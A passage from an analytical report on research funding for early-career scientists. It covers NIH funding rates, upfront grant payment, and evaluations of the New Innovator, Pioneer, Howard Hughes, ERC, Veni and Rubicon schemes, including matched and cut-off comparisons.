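| 2022 | 5,435 | 1,609 | 29.6% |
| 2023 | 5,325 | 1,587 | 29.8% |
| 2024 | 5,446 | 1,423 | 26.1% |
| 2025 | 6,065 | 1,144 | 18.9% |

The rate fell in 2025 because the number of applicants rose by 11% and the number of awardees fell by 20%. If NIH had funded as many early-stage investigators as in 2024, the rate would still have dropped to 23.5%. The extra applicants therefore explain a little over a third of the fall, and the drop in awardees explains the rest.

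Other scientists fared as badly or worse. The rate fell from 27.3% to 19.6% for established investigators, and from 15.8% to 10.0% for people new to NIH but more than ten years past their training. These rates count people, so someone who submits three applications and wins one grant counts as a success. The success rate per application for R01-equivalent grants, including renewals, fell from 18.7% to 13.0%, according to NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers*.

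The average age at first grant fell that year partly because older newcomers won 33% fewer NIH awards than in 2024. As a result, early-stage investigators rose from 56% to 60% of all newcomers. Their mean age was 40 in both years.

(NIH's counts of the two groups add up to 1,905 newcomers in 2025, more than the 1,735 in the age series. Most of the difference is probably people who didn't report their age, which is optional. NIH has ages for 1,749 of the 1,905.)

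### Paying for grants up front

NIH attributes the drop in awards partly to a change in how it pays for grants. It normally pays for a five-year project one year at a time, using each year's budget. Starting in June 2025, it required that half of the money remaining for new and renewed project grants go to grants it paid in full at the start.

Suppose an institute has $10 million for new grants, each costing $500,000 a year for five years. If it pays for every grant year by year, it can start 20. If it instead spends half the money on grants paid in full up front, at $2.5 million each, it can start 2 of those and 10 paid yearly, or 12 grants for the same $10 million. It can make up some of the difference later, because the two prepaid grants take nothing from the next four annual budgets.

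*Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), a report from the Association of American Medical Colleges, estimates that the share of new and renewed project grants paid up front rose from 10% in fiscal 2024 to 25% in 2025. The money paid this way rose from $964 million to $2.1 billion. Nearly half of these grants were small two-year exploratory awards, which displace little other funding when paid up front. R01s were only 18% of the grants paid up front but accounted for 42% of the money.

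Counts of new awards also don't show that NIH terminated or froze thousands of existing grants in 2025. *Effect of the 2025 National Institutes of Health grants disruption* (2026) compared 4,961 disrupted grants with 76,015 others. After adjusting for grant type, institution and region, it found a 77% higher risk of disruption for scientists who had never held an NIH grant before. The estimate fell to 22% in a check designed to remove differences between years, and was then compatible with no extra risk, so it is unclear whether first-time grant holders faced a higher risk than others.

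### The record in fiscal 2026

NIH had a record 1,648 early-stage awardees in fiscal 2026, 44% more than in 2025 but only 39 more than in 2022. NIH compared the total with the ten-year average of 1,323, which makes the rise look larger than a comparison with 2022 does.

Even with a record number of awardees, the funding rate for early-stage investigators would be about 27% if 6,065 applied again, still below the rates of 2022 and 2023. If the number of applicants grew by another 11%, the rate would be about 24%.

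NIH managed this while still paying some grants in full up front. AAMC estimates that it paid 22% of new and renewed project grants this way in 2026, at a cost of $1.9 billion. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, in which upfront payment strains the budget most while the practice is expanding and less once it levels off. Favouring newcomers probably helped too, since the total number of new and renewed grants of all kinds was 2% lower than in 2024, while the number of early-stage awardees was 16% higher.

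### European figures

Comparable European figures are scarce. EU Reporter put the average age of the winners of the first ERC Starting Grants under Horizon 2020, the EU research programme that began in 2014, at about 35. They were two years younger than New Innovators and eight or nine years younger than scientists who start with an R01. But the ERC's seven-year limit kept older scientists out, and a Starting Grant isn't necessarily the winner's first major grant. Jeang (2007), in *The young, not-so-young, and the 2007 Retrovirology Prize*, gives a German figure that is more comparable with the American one. German scientists were 41 on average at their first independent grant, when the American figure was about 42.

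The ERC has also concluded that scientists are taking longer to become independent. In *Changes to the ERC evaluation procedures*, ERC president Leptin (2025) gives the example of a biologist who spends five years as a postdoc and then a year or two building a team. That scientist is ready to apply just as they reach the old limit of seven years after the doctorate. From 2027, researchers can apply for a Starting Grant at any time from the doctorate until ten years after it. The average age of winners may therefore change even if career paths stay the same.

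Leptin says that success rates in the old five-year window were slightly lower in the first year and equal in all the others. This is some evidence against the concern that a longer window will favour its oldest applicants, but the new window is ten years long, so the pattern may not hold.

Competition is also growing in Europe. In the 2026 round, the ERC funded 421 of 4,807 proposals, or 8.8%, down from about 12% the year before (ERC, 2026). The number of proposals rose by 22%, while grants fell by 12%.

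### Whether older newcomers do safer work

Average age at first grant can't show whether scientists who wait longer become more cautious, though that suspicion is why many people worry about it. Different career histories can raise the average in the same way. A scientist who wins a first R01 at 45 may have spent years gathering preliminary data for a safe project or being turned down for a bold one. Others came late to science, or ran a laboratory on university start-up money before they needed NIH funding, as the American Society for Cell Biology (ASCB) points out.

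Matthews and colleagues looked for a link between age and innovation among 96 scientists who won Nobel Prizes for biomedical work between 1980 and 2010. They were 41 on average when they published their prize-winning work, and 57% were younger than that year's average first-time NIH grantee. Many great discoveries are therefore made before the usual age for a first NIH grant, but the study doesn't show that younger scientists are more likely to make them, because it didn't count how many scientists of each age were trying. *Inequalities in the distribution of National Institutes of Health research project grant funding* (Lauer and Roychowdhury, 2021) cites evidence that career stage and scientific impact are unrelated. Neither finding is about risk, because we can't infer from a discovery's importance how likely the project was to fail.

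Scientists also don't need a grant of their own to do daring work. Carol Greider was a graduate student of about 24 when she began publishing the research that won her a Nobel Prize. The NIH grant that paid for it belonged to her supervisor, Elizabeth Blackburn.

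## What comparisons of winners with similar scientists show

To measure how a reserved award affects its winners, an evaluator would need to know what they would have done without it. Age statistics don't show this. Evaluators usually estimate it with a matched comparison, which compares winners with similar scientists who did not win. NIH commissioned the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre, to do one for the first three rounds of the New Innovator Award, 2007 to 2009.

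In *An Outcome Evaluation of the National Institutes of Health Director's New Innovator Award Program*, Tinkle and colleagues (2016) compared all 115 winners with 115 early-stage investigators who won their first R01 in the same years. They concluded that the award attracted innovative, high-risk and impactful research, and neither sped up nor slowed down its winners' careers. They stressed that their evaluation does not show the award caused the differences they found.

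### Choosing whom to compare

In those years the New Innovator Award paid $1.5 million in direct costs over five years, about as much as a five-year R01. Everyone in the comparison therefore had a large grant, so the comparison tests whether the type of grant matters.

The team began with 2,965 R01 winners who appeared to be early-stage investigators. For each New Innovator, it looked among them for people of the same gender, with the same type of degree and institution, whose grant began in the same year. An algorithm then picked the one closest in research topic and number of earlier papers. To measure topic, software sorted the words in grant abstracts into 90 groups, one of which contained "nicotine", "cigarette" and "quit".

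The match worked well for the number of earlier papers, which averaged 26 for New Innovators and 27 for R01 winners. But the team did not match on university prestige or citations, both of which reviewers may care about. It wanted to include prestige but found no ranking that covered enough of the universities. Citations turned out to differ a lot between the two groups.

In a companion study, *An Evaluation of the National Institutes of Health Director's New Innovator Award Program Finalists*, the same researchers (Tinkle and colleagues, 2016) compared the New Innovators with 120 applicants who scored well in review but received no award. Like the winners, these finalists chose this competition and proposed something bold, which may not be true of the R01 winners. However, reviewers presumably had a reason to prefer the winners. The team also left out finalists who won the award in another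 round, which probably removed some of the strongest.

### Whether the work was riskier

The team surveyed New Innovators and R01 winners about their research, but only 49 New Innovators (43%) and 42 R01 winners (37%) answered. Both members replied in only 19 of the 115 pairs, so the team compared the two groups as a whole and lost much of the benefit of matching. Respondents did resemble non-respondents in gender, degree, earlier papers and year of award.

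Respondents rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The effect size, r, measures how clearly the two groups' answers differ. By convention, 0.1 is small, 0.3 is moderate and 0.5 is large.

| Statement | New Innovators | R01 winners | Effect size (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| My research was different from what NIH typically funds | 1.59 | −0.26 | 0.68 |
| The award gave me the freedom to pursue non-traditional research | 1.92 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
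| I had little or no preliminary data when I applied | 0.49 | −1.38 | 0.62 |
| The research was a significant departure from previous research | 1.02 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| It required knowledge from outside my field | 1.51 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| It was at odds with prevailing thinking | 1.39 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| It required a novel technique or equipment | 1.29 | 0.88 | 0.17 (not statistically significant) |

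The largest differences are in how well the project suited NIH's usual way of funding research. The differences in the science itself are smaller, and New Innovators had a reason to exaggerate them because they had won their grants by arguing that their ideas were unconventional.

Their funding history is more convincing. The team interviewed 15 New Innovators, nine of whom had sent a similar proposal elsewhere before or while applying for the award. Most of these were R01 applications that failed. The interviewees thought reviewers had found the proposals too risky, too ambitious or too short of preliminary data. In the survey, only 8% of New Innovators thought a traditional NIH grant would probably have funded their project. By contrast, one R01 winner believed he had failed to win a New Innovator Award because he had too much preliminary data.

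To check these self-reports, the team asked senior scientists to judge the research. Each survey respondent chose the three outputs, usually papers, that best represented what the grant had achieved. The team removed the names and did not tell reviewers which grant had paid for the work. It offered $500 each to 246 scientists with long-running R01s and experience on NIH review committees, and 78 (32%) took part. Most sets of papers had two to four reviewers.

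The reviewers used the same scale from −2 to 2:

| Reviewers' judgement of the research | New Innovators | R01 winners |
|---|---|---|
| Pursued an approach that was contrary to the norm | 1.20 | 0.73 |
| Introduced radically different tools | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Was innovative | 1.15 | 0.85 |
| Will revolutionise the field | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Was at odds with prevailing thinking | 0.74 | 0.80 (no significant difference) |
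| Was rigorous | 1.34 | 1.43 |

New Innovators seem to have stood out more for how they worked than for challenging accepted ideas. The reviewers also rated R01 research as slightly more rigorous, which the evaluation suggests may be because R01 projects are more incremental.

This is fairly good evidence that the award paid for more original research, since the reviewers did not know whose work they were reading. It is much weaker evidence about risk, because the reviewers saw only the outputs that each scientist had picked as the best. A project that fails completely may produce nothing to pick, so the reviewers could not tell how many attempts had failed.

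The evaluation also can't show whether the award made anyone take more risks, because the winners might have pursued bold ideas anyway. The finalists had proposed similar projects without getting the money, so asking what became of those projects could have helped to settle this. If most finalists had dropped them for safer ones, this would suggest that the award makes risky work possible. But the team asked finalists only about their careers, and 36 of the 120 (30%) replied.

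### Papers and citations

Scientists must name the NIH grants that supported a paper, so the team could count the papers credited to each award. This analysis covers all 115 pairs and does not depend on who answered a survey.

| Median scientist in each group | New Innovators | R01 winners | Effect size (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers credited to the grant | 12 | 14 | −0.15 |
| Average delay between award and paper | 4.1 years | 3.7 years | 0.27 |
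| Average citations per paper | 26.4 | 20.4 | 0.18 |
| Average Relative Citation Ratio | 2.05 | 1.57 | 0.23 |
| h-index of these papers | 8 | 8 | −0.05 (not statistically significant) |

The Relative Citation Ratio adjusts for differences in citation habits between fields. The h-index is the largest number h for which a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each.

New Innovators published fewer papers from their grants than R01 winners did, and the papers came about five months later on average. This is to be expected of work that starts from scratch, since R01 winners begin with preliminary data, some of which may be nearly ready to publish. Eight of the 15 New Innovators interviewed said that risky research or the need to develop new methods had slowed their early progress and delayed publication.

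New Innovators' papers also collected about 30% more citations each, but the award may not be the reason, because their work was already more cited before they won. Their earlier papers had roughly 51% more citations each than those of the matched R01 winners (the evaluation reports the difference as 0.412 in natural logarithms, and e^0.412 ≈ 1.51). The two groups had published about the same number of papers before the award.

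The advantage shrank after the award. Across all papers the scientists published from a year after winning, not only those credited to the grant, New Innovators had about 11% more citations per paper. The margin of error ranges from 6% fewer to 31% more, so there may have been no difference.

These figures also allow a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change over time among winners with the change among non-winners. The ratio of New Innovators' citations to those of R01 winners fell from about 1.51 to about 1.11, a relative fall of 27%. Taken at face value, this would mean the New Innovator Award made its winners' papers less influential than an R01 would have.

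Regression to the mean is a more likely explanation. Review panels tend to choose people who have recently had an unusually successful paper, and few scientists can repeat that every few years. The winners' average would probably have fallen whichever grant they won. Riskier projects may also have produced more papers that few people cited. The evaluation can't separate these explanations.

The comparison with finalists shows much the same pattern. Before the funding decision, New Innovators had about 40% more citations per paper than finalists. Afterwards, the difference was about 7% and no longer statistically significant. But New Innovators published in more prestigious journals than either comparison group both before and after the decision.

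This illustrates the main limit of matching, which balances only the characteristics it includes. The team could have made the comparison fairer by also matching on citations. But reviewers also read an essay about the applicant's idea and looked for signs of creativity, and no database records what impressed them. If the reviewers were good at spotting promising scientists, winners would do better than their matches even if the award had no effect.

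Averages can also hide the breakthroughs that a high-risk scheme is meant to produce. Suppose one scientist publishes ten papers with 25 citations each, while another publishes nine that nobody cites and one with 250 citations. Both average 25, but only the second had a breakthrough. Tinkle and colleagues compared averages and medians but did not count how many papers were major successes or complete failures.

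### Winning the next grant

A New Innovator Award can't be renewed, so its holders must eventually win other money. The team counted the NIH applications and grants of all three groups over the following eight years:

| | New Innovators | Finalists | R01 winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications for new NIH grants, per person | 10.2 | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| Share of those applications funded | 20% | 19% | 16% |
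| New NIH grants won, per person | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Won at least one new NIH grant | 76% | 73% | 57% |
| Won at least one new R01 | 60% | 56% | 37% |
| Renewed an R01 | 10% | 17% | 24% |
| Won a new R01 or renewed one | 62% | 60% | 50% |

Compared only with the R01 winners, New Innovators did very well, winning twice as many new grants. This was mainly because they applied much more often. R01 winners could renew the grant they had, but this explains little of the difference. They renewed 19 more R01s than New Innovators did (30 versus 11), while New Innovators won 117 more new grants.

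The finalists' results suggest that the award was not the main reason. Finalists did almost as well without it as the New Innovators did with it, and the only statistically significant difference in new grants won was in Pioneer Awards. New Innovators applied for far more of those and won eight, while finalists won two. Ambitious scientists who enter this competition seem to win later grants whether or not they win the award.

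The award may still have helped the winners. A finalist who won an R01 two years later may have spent that time writing applications, or may have dropped the bold idea to get funded. The counts show only that finalists received money, not what research it paid for.

A good many New Innovators struggled to move on to ordinary funding. Within the eight years, 46 of the 115 (40%) won no new R01, and 44 (38%) had neither a new one nor a renewal. For R01 winners the second figure was 50%, although the difference was not statistically significant. (The evaluation's conclusion describes the 38% as the share with no new R01, but it matches the figure that includes renewals.)

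Some of the reasons were side effects of the award. A third of the New Innovators interviewed said that slow publication had made it harder to win follow-on funding. Three had needed to propose more conservative ideas or run a safer line of research alongside the risky one. Two thought they had been hurt by losing early-stage status, which would have favoured their R01 applications. Others felt that review committees either thought they already had enough money or were waiting to see the results of the award.

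### Tenure and careers

The survey found little difference in the scientists' careers. About nine in ten in each group had expanded their laboratories, and 20% of New Innovators and 24% of R01 winners had changed institutions. But more New Innovators had been covered in the popular press (76% against 53%). The finalists' careers looked much the same as the winners', except that fewer finalists had had their research featured on a journal cover (17% against 41%).

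The two groups of grant winners also reported similar rates of tenure. But the test had only a 45% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the sample. Thirteen New Innovators at institutions that grant tenure did not yet have it, and nine of them had applied. Five R01 winners did not have it, and none had applied. These numbers are too small to rule out that the award delays tenure for some.

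In the interviews, three of the 15 New Innovators reported trouble convincing their tenure committees that the award was equivalent to an R01. Another did not get tenure until after winning an R01. One scientist had trouble because the award had ended before the tenure review, and the committee wanted to see current funding. Some universities value an R01 partly because its holder can renew it, which is not possible with the New Innovator Award.

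These accounts probably overstate how common the problem was. NIH was interested in tenure, so the team chose to interview people who did not have it or had given unclear answers. Six of the 15 New Innovators said the award had helped their careers, and another six said it had helped but also caused difficulties. Eleven said their colleagues regarded it as prestigious, while no R01 winner said this of an R01. An R01 does not guarantee security either, as one winner was promoted after receiving the grant, then failed to renew it and was removed from the tenure track.

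When asked how to improve the award, seven New Innovators suggested more time to finish, with no additional money, and four suggested a chance to compete for renewal. Both changes would help a scientist whose first approach fails and who needs more than five years to try another.

### The Pioneer Award

The Pioneer Award had an earlier evaluation. According to NIH's *Pioneer Comparison Evaluations*, NIH started the award as an experiment, partly in response to researchers who thought an applicant's past innovations should count for more.

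Lal, Wilson and colleagues (2012), in *An Outcome Evaluation of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Director's Pioneer Award*, studied the 35 winners from 2004 to 2006. They began by distinguishing two ways such a scheme might succeed. It might make everyone's research somewhat better, or it might produce more extreme successes but also more failures. The second is closer to what funders of high-risk research say they want.

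The team used several comparison groups because no single one was adequate:

| Comparison group | How the Pioneers did on measures of impact | Main difference from the Pioneers |
|---|---|---|
| 35 matched R01 winners | As well or better | Smaller grants |
| 30 random sets of R01s, each costing as much in total as the Pioneer Awards | As well or better on citations and journal prestige, but with fewer papers | Different people and research topics |
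| 30 Pioneer finalists | As well or better | Unknown later funding |
| 39 Howard Hughes investigators | As well or worse | Larger and longer support |

The first two comparison groups have opposite weaknesses. The team matched R01 winners to Pioneers on research topic, time since their degree, institutional standing, earlier NIH funding and early-career prizes, but couldn't also match them on grant size. The Pioneer grants yielded 518 papers and the matched R01s 295, but the Pioneers' extra money could account for much of the difference. Only 183 of the 12,007 new R01s were similar in size to the Pioneer grants, which provided $2.5 million in direct costs. Most of those 183 funded clinical research, while the Pioneers did more basic science.

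The random sets of R01s each contained two to three times as many grants as the Pioneer group, so they show what NIH could have got for the same money. However, NIH had picked the Pioneers for exceptional creativity, and their institutions had different research rankings from those of the average R01 winner. If the Pioneers produced more influential papers per grant, the difference may be due more to the people than to the award.

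The team also asked 94 experts to rate the impact and innovativeness of each scientist's top papers. The experts did not know which type of grant had funded a paper, but they could see its authors and journal, so a famous name could have influenced their ratings. This risk was smaller in the later New Innovator review.

### Howard Hughes investigators

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute is a useful comparison for both NIH awards because it gives scientists freedom for much longer. According to Lal and colleagues, it spent about $650,000 a year in direct costs on each investigator, renewed about 80% of appointments after the first five years, and kept investigators for 15 years on average.

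Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, asked whether this freedom leads to more breakthroughs. They compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied on NIH grants. They gave more weight to the prizewinners whose records most resembled those of the Hughes investigators, then used difference-in-differences to compare how each group's work changed.

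Unlike the New Innovator evaluation, this study counted successes and failures separately:

| Outcome | Estimated effect of a Hughes appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Papers among the most-cited 1% | 96% more |
| "Flops", papers cited less than the scientist's least-cited earlier paper | 35% more |

The Hughes investigators also moved further into new topics, judging by the keywords attached to their papers.

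The extra flops are weaker evidence that the investigators made riskier bets than the authors suggest. The authors reasoned that if the institute had merely picked rising stars, one would expect more hits but not more flops. But the investigators also published 39% more papers, so an unchanged failure rate would have produced about 39% more flops, and they had 35% more. The chance that any one paper would flop therefore hardly changed, while the chance that it would be a hit rose by about 41% (1.96 ÷ 1.39 ≈ 1.41). This looks more like better research than like a trade of more failures for more breakthroughs, although a count of papers misses projects that failed so badly that they produced none.

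There are three main objections to crediting these results to the institute's patience. First, its investigators had more money, which could buy better equipment and attract better students. Second, the institute may have chosen people who were about to do their best work. Difference-in-differences removes fixed differences between the groups, such as one being more talented throughout, but not a difference that was about to appear. Third, the appointment is famous, so other scientists may pay more attention to an investigator's papers.

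Even if the effect is real, it may not carry over to newcomers. These investigators already had laboratories and strong records when the institute appointed them, and they could expect a lenient first review and often many more years of support. A New Innovator gets five years, with no renewal, and then returns to ordinary competition. If the prospect of long-term support is what makes risk-taking worthwhile, a single five-year grant would have a smaller effect.

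### The ERC's ratings of finished projects

The ERC has used a simpler method, asking independent scientists to rate samples of completed projects. The first such review, published in 2016, covered 199 projects by early-career and established researchers. The reviewers rated about a fifth as breakthroughs, half as major advances and about a quarter as incremental contributions. They judged that only a few per cent had contributed little or nothing.

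These results are impressive, but the reviewers did not rate projects by similar scientists whom the ERC had turned down, so we can't tell whether those projects would have been rated as highly. The ERC funds a small minority of applicants and picks them for excellence, and many of the winners would probably have produced major advances with other funding. Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as a "major advance", or be generous to projects they know won a prestigious grant. If they had rated a mixture of funded and unfunded work without knowing which was which, any generosity would have applied equally to both.

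The ratings also raise doubts about how risky the projects were. With a 5% chance of success each, about ten of the 199 would have succeeded, but reviewers saw a breakthrough or major advance in about 140. Some projects may have missed their original aim and found something else of value. But if nearly all the projects a funder backs turn out well, either the funder is unusually good at picking risky projects that succeed, or most of the projects weren't very risky.

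## What comparisons at the funding cut-off show

A matched comparison can't rule out that reviewers saw something in the winners that nobody measured. Researchers can largely avoid this problem when a funder ranks its applicants and funds them from the top down until the money runs out. The last person to get a grant and the first to miss out have nearly the same rank, and a slightly larger budget would have paid for both. If, across many such pairs, the winners later fare differently from those who just missed out, the grant is the likely reason.

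### How the two methods work

Regression discontinuity compares applicants ranked just above the funding cut-off with those ranked just below it. Suppose a funder ranks ten applicants and funds the top five. Suppose also that better-ranked applicants would publish more even without a grant, and that a grant adds two papers to each winner's output.

| Rank | Grant | Papers in the five years before | Papers in the five years after |
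|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 11 | 16 |
| 2 | Yes | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | Yes | 9 | 14 |
| 4 | Yes | 8 | 13 |
| 5 | Yes | 7 | 12 |
| 6 | No | 6 | 9 |
| 7 | No | 5 | 8 |
| 8 | No | 4 | 7 |
| 9 | No | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | No | 2 | 5 |

After the decision, winners publish 14 papers on average and non-winners 7. This difference of seven overstates the effect of the grant, because the winners were already more productive. Comparing only the fifth and sixth applicants reduces it to three (12 against 9), but one of those three papers still reflects the difference in rank. To remove it, researchers fit a trend line to the results on each side and extend both lines to the cut-off, halfway between ranks 5 and 6. There, the winners' line is at 11.5 papers and the non-winners' is at 9.5, so the true effect is two papers.

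The method assumes that applicants cannot control exactly which side of the cut-off they land on. This is usually true, because the cut-off depends on the budget and on how much money better-ranked applicants request. Researchers can also check that applicants on the two sides had similar records before the decision. The main drawback is that only applicants near the cut-off are informative. Each panel has few of them, so researchers pool many panels and years, and measure each applicant's distance from their own panel's cut-off.

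A difference-in-differences comparison uses all applicants. In the example, the winners' average rises by five papers, from 9 to 14, and the non-winners' rises by three, from 4 to 7. The estimated effect of the grant is the difference between these increases, which is again two papers. This assumes that the winners would also have gained three without the grant.

The two methods can give different answers even when both work perfectly. Suppose the grant adds five papers for each of the top two applicants and none for the other three winners. Difference-in-differences gives an average effect of two papers, while regression discontinuity, applied to the three applicants nearest the cut-off on each side, gives zero.

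### Four groups of applicants

*The Long-Term Causal Effects of Winning an ERC Grant* (Ghirelli, Havari and colleagues, 2023) applies both methods to people who applied for ERC grants between 2007 and 2013. Two other studies cover Dutch grants for recent PhD graduates. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) examines the Veni, a national research grant, and *Getting off to a flying start?* (Non, van Honk and colleagues, 2022) examines the Rubicon, which pays for a research stay abroad. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) examines junior scientists in the United States who applied for an R01 between 1990 and 2005, within three years of their first application to NIH.

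| Grant | Value | Applicants studied | Followed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERC Starting Grant | Up to €1.5 million over five years | 2,117 winners and 1,404 non-winners | Up to 9 years |
| Veni | €250,000 | Those up to six places either side of the cut-off | 8 years for funding, 10 to 16 for professorships |
| R01 | About $1.3 million over five years | 561 narrow winners and 623 near misses | 10 years |
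| Rubicon | Up to two years' salary, travel and research costs | 375 winners and 498 non-winners within four places of the cut-off | 5 years |

Of these four grants, only the ERC's was explicitly meant to support high-risk research. The other three studies are useful mainly as evidence of how winning or losing an early grant affects a newcomer.

### Papers and citations near the cut-off

Near the cut-off, winning an ERC Starting Grant had no statistically significant effect on how many papers a scientist published, how many appeared in leading journals, or how often other researchers cited them. This was true in each of the nine years that Ghirelli and colleagues examined. All the applicants had passed the first step of ERC review, which only about 30% of proposals did, so the non-winners were strong candidates too.

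The study could still have missed a fairly large effect, such as a gain of several papers per scientist. It shows the later estimates only in charts, but its figures for applicants' records just before the decision give an idea of its precision. At that point, Starting Grant winners near the cut-off had published an estimated 0.8 more papers than non-winners, with a margin of error of about 4.5 papers either way (1.96 times the standard error of 2.294). The margin is probably wider after careers have had nine years to diverge.

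Physics was the exception, with Starting Grant winners near the cut-off publishing more papers and having a higher h-index than non-winners. But the team tested five measures in each of 11 fields. With 55 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about three significant results, so the physics finding may be a fluke.

Non and colleagues give fuller figures for the Rubicon. The table shows their estimates after adjusting for gender, discipline and earlier record, with margins of error calculated from their standard errors:

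| Outcome in the five years after applying | Average for non-winners | Estimated effect of the grant | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped publishing | 14% | 0.8 points lower | 9.0 lower to 7.4 higher |
| Papers | 9.5 | 1.0 more | 1.0 fewer to 3.0 more |
| Citations per paper, where 1 is average for the field | 1.68 | 0.15 lower | 0.64 lower to 0.34 higher |
| Share of papers among the field's most-cited 10% | 19% | 0.4 points lower | 5.5 lower to 4.7 higher |
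| New co-authors | 21.9 | 0.5 fewer | 6.7 fewer to 5.8 more |

None of these effects is statistically significant. The plain comparison in the first row, where 6% of winners and 14% of non-winners stopped publishing, is misleading. Most of the difference disappears once the analysis accounts for rank and earlier record.

The result depends partly on how far from the cut-off the team looked. When it included applicants up to six places away, the estimated gain rose to about 1.5 papers, which was close to significant (p = 0.072). Before adjusting for earlier record, winners in this larger group were also 6.5 percentage points less likely to stop publishing, a clearly significant difference. A wider range gives more precise estimates, but the people being compared are less alike. The team found no effect on another measure of staying in research, whether someone had published after 2017.

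Bol and colleagues found similar results for the Veni grant. Better-ranked applicants had more papers and citations both before and after the competition, but there was no jump at the cut-off, so the grant did not noticeably raise its winners' output.

### Why early winners keep winning

The Veni did have a large effect on who won money later. Bol and colleagues followed its applicants into the competition for the Vidi, a mid-career grant of up to €800,000 from the same Dutch programme:

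| | Just missed a Veni | Just won a Veni |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a Vidi | 40% | 59% |
| Won a Vidi | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 19% | 28% |

The team also added up what each scientist won in four large competitions, two Dutch and two run by the ERC, excluding the Veni itself. Four years after the Veni decision, narrow winners had received about €40,000 more on average than those who had just missed out. After eight years the gap was about €180,000, and the winners had received more than twice as much in total. Winners won grants more often than non-winners, but their grants were no larger.

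Sociologists call this pattern cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect, after the line in Matthew's gospel about giving more to those who already have. It is hard to demonstrate with ordinary career records, because a scientist who keeps winning may simply be better. The Dutch evidence is more convincing because it compares applicants one or two places below the cut-off with those just above it. Based on rank alone, the two groups would be expected to do about equally well in later competitions, but success rose sharply at the cut-off and nowhere else in the ranking, which suggests that the award itself made the difference.

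Part of the gap arose because unsuccessful applicants applied for the next grant less often, although most had not left academia or moved abroad. The table gives a rough estimate of this effect. About 25% of the non-winners who applied for a Vidi got one (10 ÷ 40), compared with 44% of the Veni winners who applied (26 ÷ 59). If non-winners had applied as often as winners and kept their own success rate, about 15% of them would have won a Vidi instead of 10%, closing about 30% of the gap. If the extra applicants had succeeded as often as the Veni winners, about half the gap would have closed.

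The rest of the gap comes from the higher success rate among winners who applied. Since the Veni had not measurably improved their publications, Bol and colleagues think reviewers may have treated the earlier grant as a mark of quality. The winners may also have had more time to write a good proposal. The figures can't separate these explanations or show whether the non-winners who didn't apply would have been weaker candidates.

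Someone who misses a grant by one place may conclude that there is no point in applying again. Funders could tell unsuccessful applicants how close they came, which would cost little. One nearly arbitrary decision can affect a scientist's chances for a decade or more, which matters for schemes that reserve money for newcomers. Early grants may therefore be valuable to the people who win them even if they don't increase the amount of good research.

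### Near misses who stayed in the NIH system

Wang, Jones and Wang found that narrowly missing an R01 grant raised junior applicants' chance of disappearing permanently from NIH's records over the next ten years by about 13 percentage points. But those who remained published about as many papers as the narrow winners, and their papers were more influential.

A paper counted as a "hit" if it was among the most-cited 5% in its field and year. In the first five years, 16.1% of the near misses' papers were hits, compared with 13.3% of the narrow winners'. The near misses' papers also averaged more citations, 32.3 compared with 27.0. The advantage persisted over the next five years.

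NIH funds a few applications below the cut-off, so the team used a version of regression discontinuity that predicts funding from which side of the cut-off an application fell on, then uses that prediction in place of the actual decision. By this method, a near miss raised the share of hit papers over ten years by 6.1 percentage points and citations per paper by 34%. Both results were only just significant at the 5% level (p = 0.041 and p = 0.046). Applicants who narrowly missed funding also published an estimated 3.6 more hit papers each, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.098).

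The departure of weaker scientists could explain some of the near misses' advantage over narrow winners. For example, two groups of 100 scientists might publish equally often, each with 13 hits per 100 papers. If 12 people who never write a hit leave one group, that group's rate rises to about 15 per 100 (13 ÷ 0.88), although nobody has improved. This is an increase of 14%, compared with the actual gap of 21%.

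The team ran a stricter version of this test on the real data, removing narrow winners with many papers but few hits until both groups had lost the same share of people. This artificially raised the remaining winners' average, but the near misses still had a higher share of hits and more citations per paper. Wang, Jones and Wang concluded that the setback itself probably helped some people, perhaps because they learned something from it or worked harder afterwards. They checked whether the near misses had found better collaborators or changed institution or research topic, but none of these explained the difference.

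NIH should not reject applicants to improve their later work, even if rejection has that effect on those who persist. The comparison of hit rates leaves out the scientists who left, and an R01 kept roughly one in eight of these marginal applicants in the NIH system. A funder worried about losing newcomers might reasonably care more about keeping them than about the citations of those who stayed.

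### Where unsuccessful applicants find money

Cut-off studies compare people who win a particular grant with people who miss it, many of whom then find other support. If a non-winner does nearly the same research with other funding, their career will look like a winner's even though the money helped both.

Ghirelli and colleagues counted the different grants that ERC applicants acknowledged in their papers. Near the cut-off, winners later acknowledged more EU grants than non-winners, but not more grants in total. The team concluded that unsuccessful applicants had made up the difference with national, regional or university money.

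This is only moderately good evidence. The team counted grants without knowing their size, so a small university grant counted as much as an ERC grant worth €1.5 million. It also counted grants held by co-authors. The team dropped rejected applicants who won an ERC grant in a later round. These made up nearly a fifth of the rejected applications, 720 across the Starting Grants and the ERC's Advanced Grants for established researchers. An ERC grant is itself an EU grant, so excluding these people automatically makes non-winners look less successful at winning EU money.

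Results from places where scientists had few other sources of funding support the idea that other money hides a grant's effect. Ghirelli and colleagues review studies of national grants in Chile and Argentina and of grants to scientists in the former Soviet Union. Winners there published one or two more papers than non-winners over the next few years. In Chile, however, winners' papers did not receive more citations each.

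Switzerland is another useful case because the Swiss National Science Foundation provides most of its universities' outside research money. In *The Value of Research Funding for Knowledge Creation and Dissemination*, Heyard and Hottenrott (2020) examined 20,476 applications to the foundation from 2005 to 2019. Winners published about one extra article in each of the three years after funding, and the effect was especially large for younger researchers. But the study matched winners with non-winners who had similar scores and backgrounds, rather than comparing only applicants near the cut-off, so unseen differences may explain part of the result.

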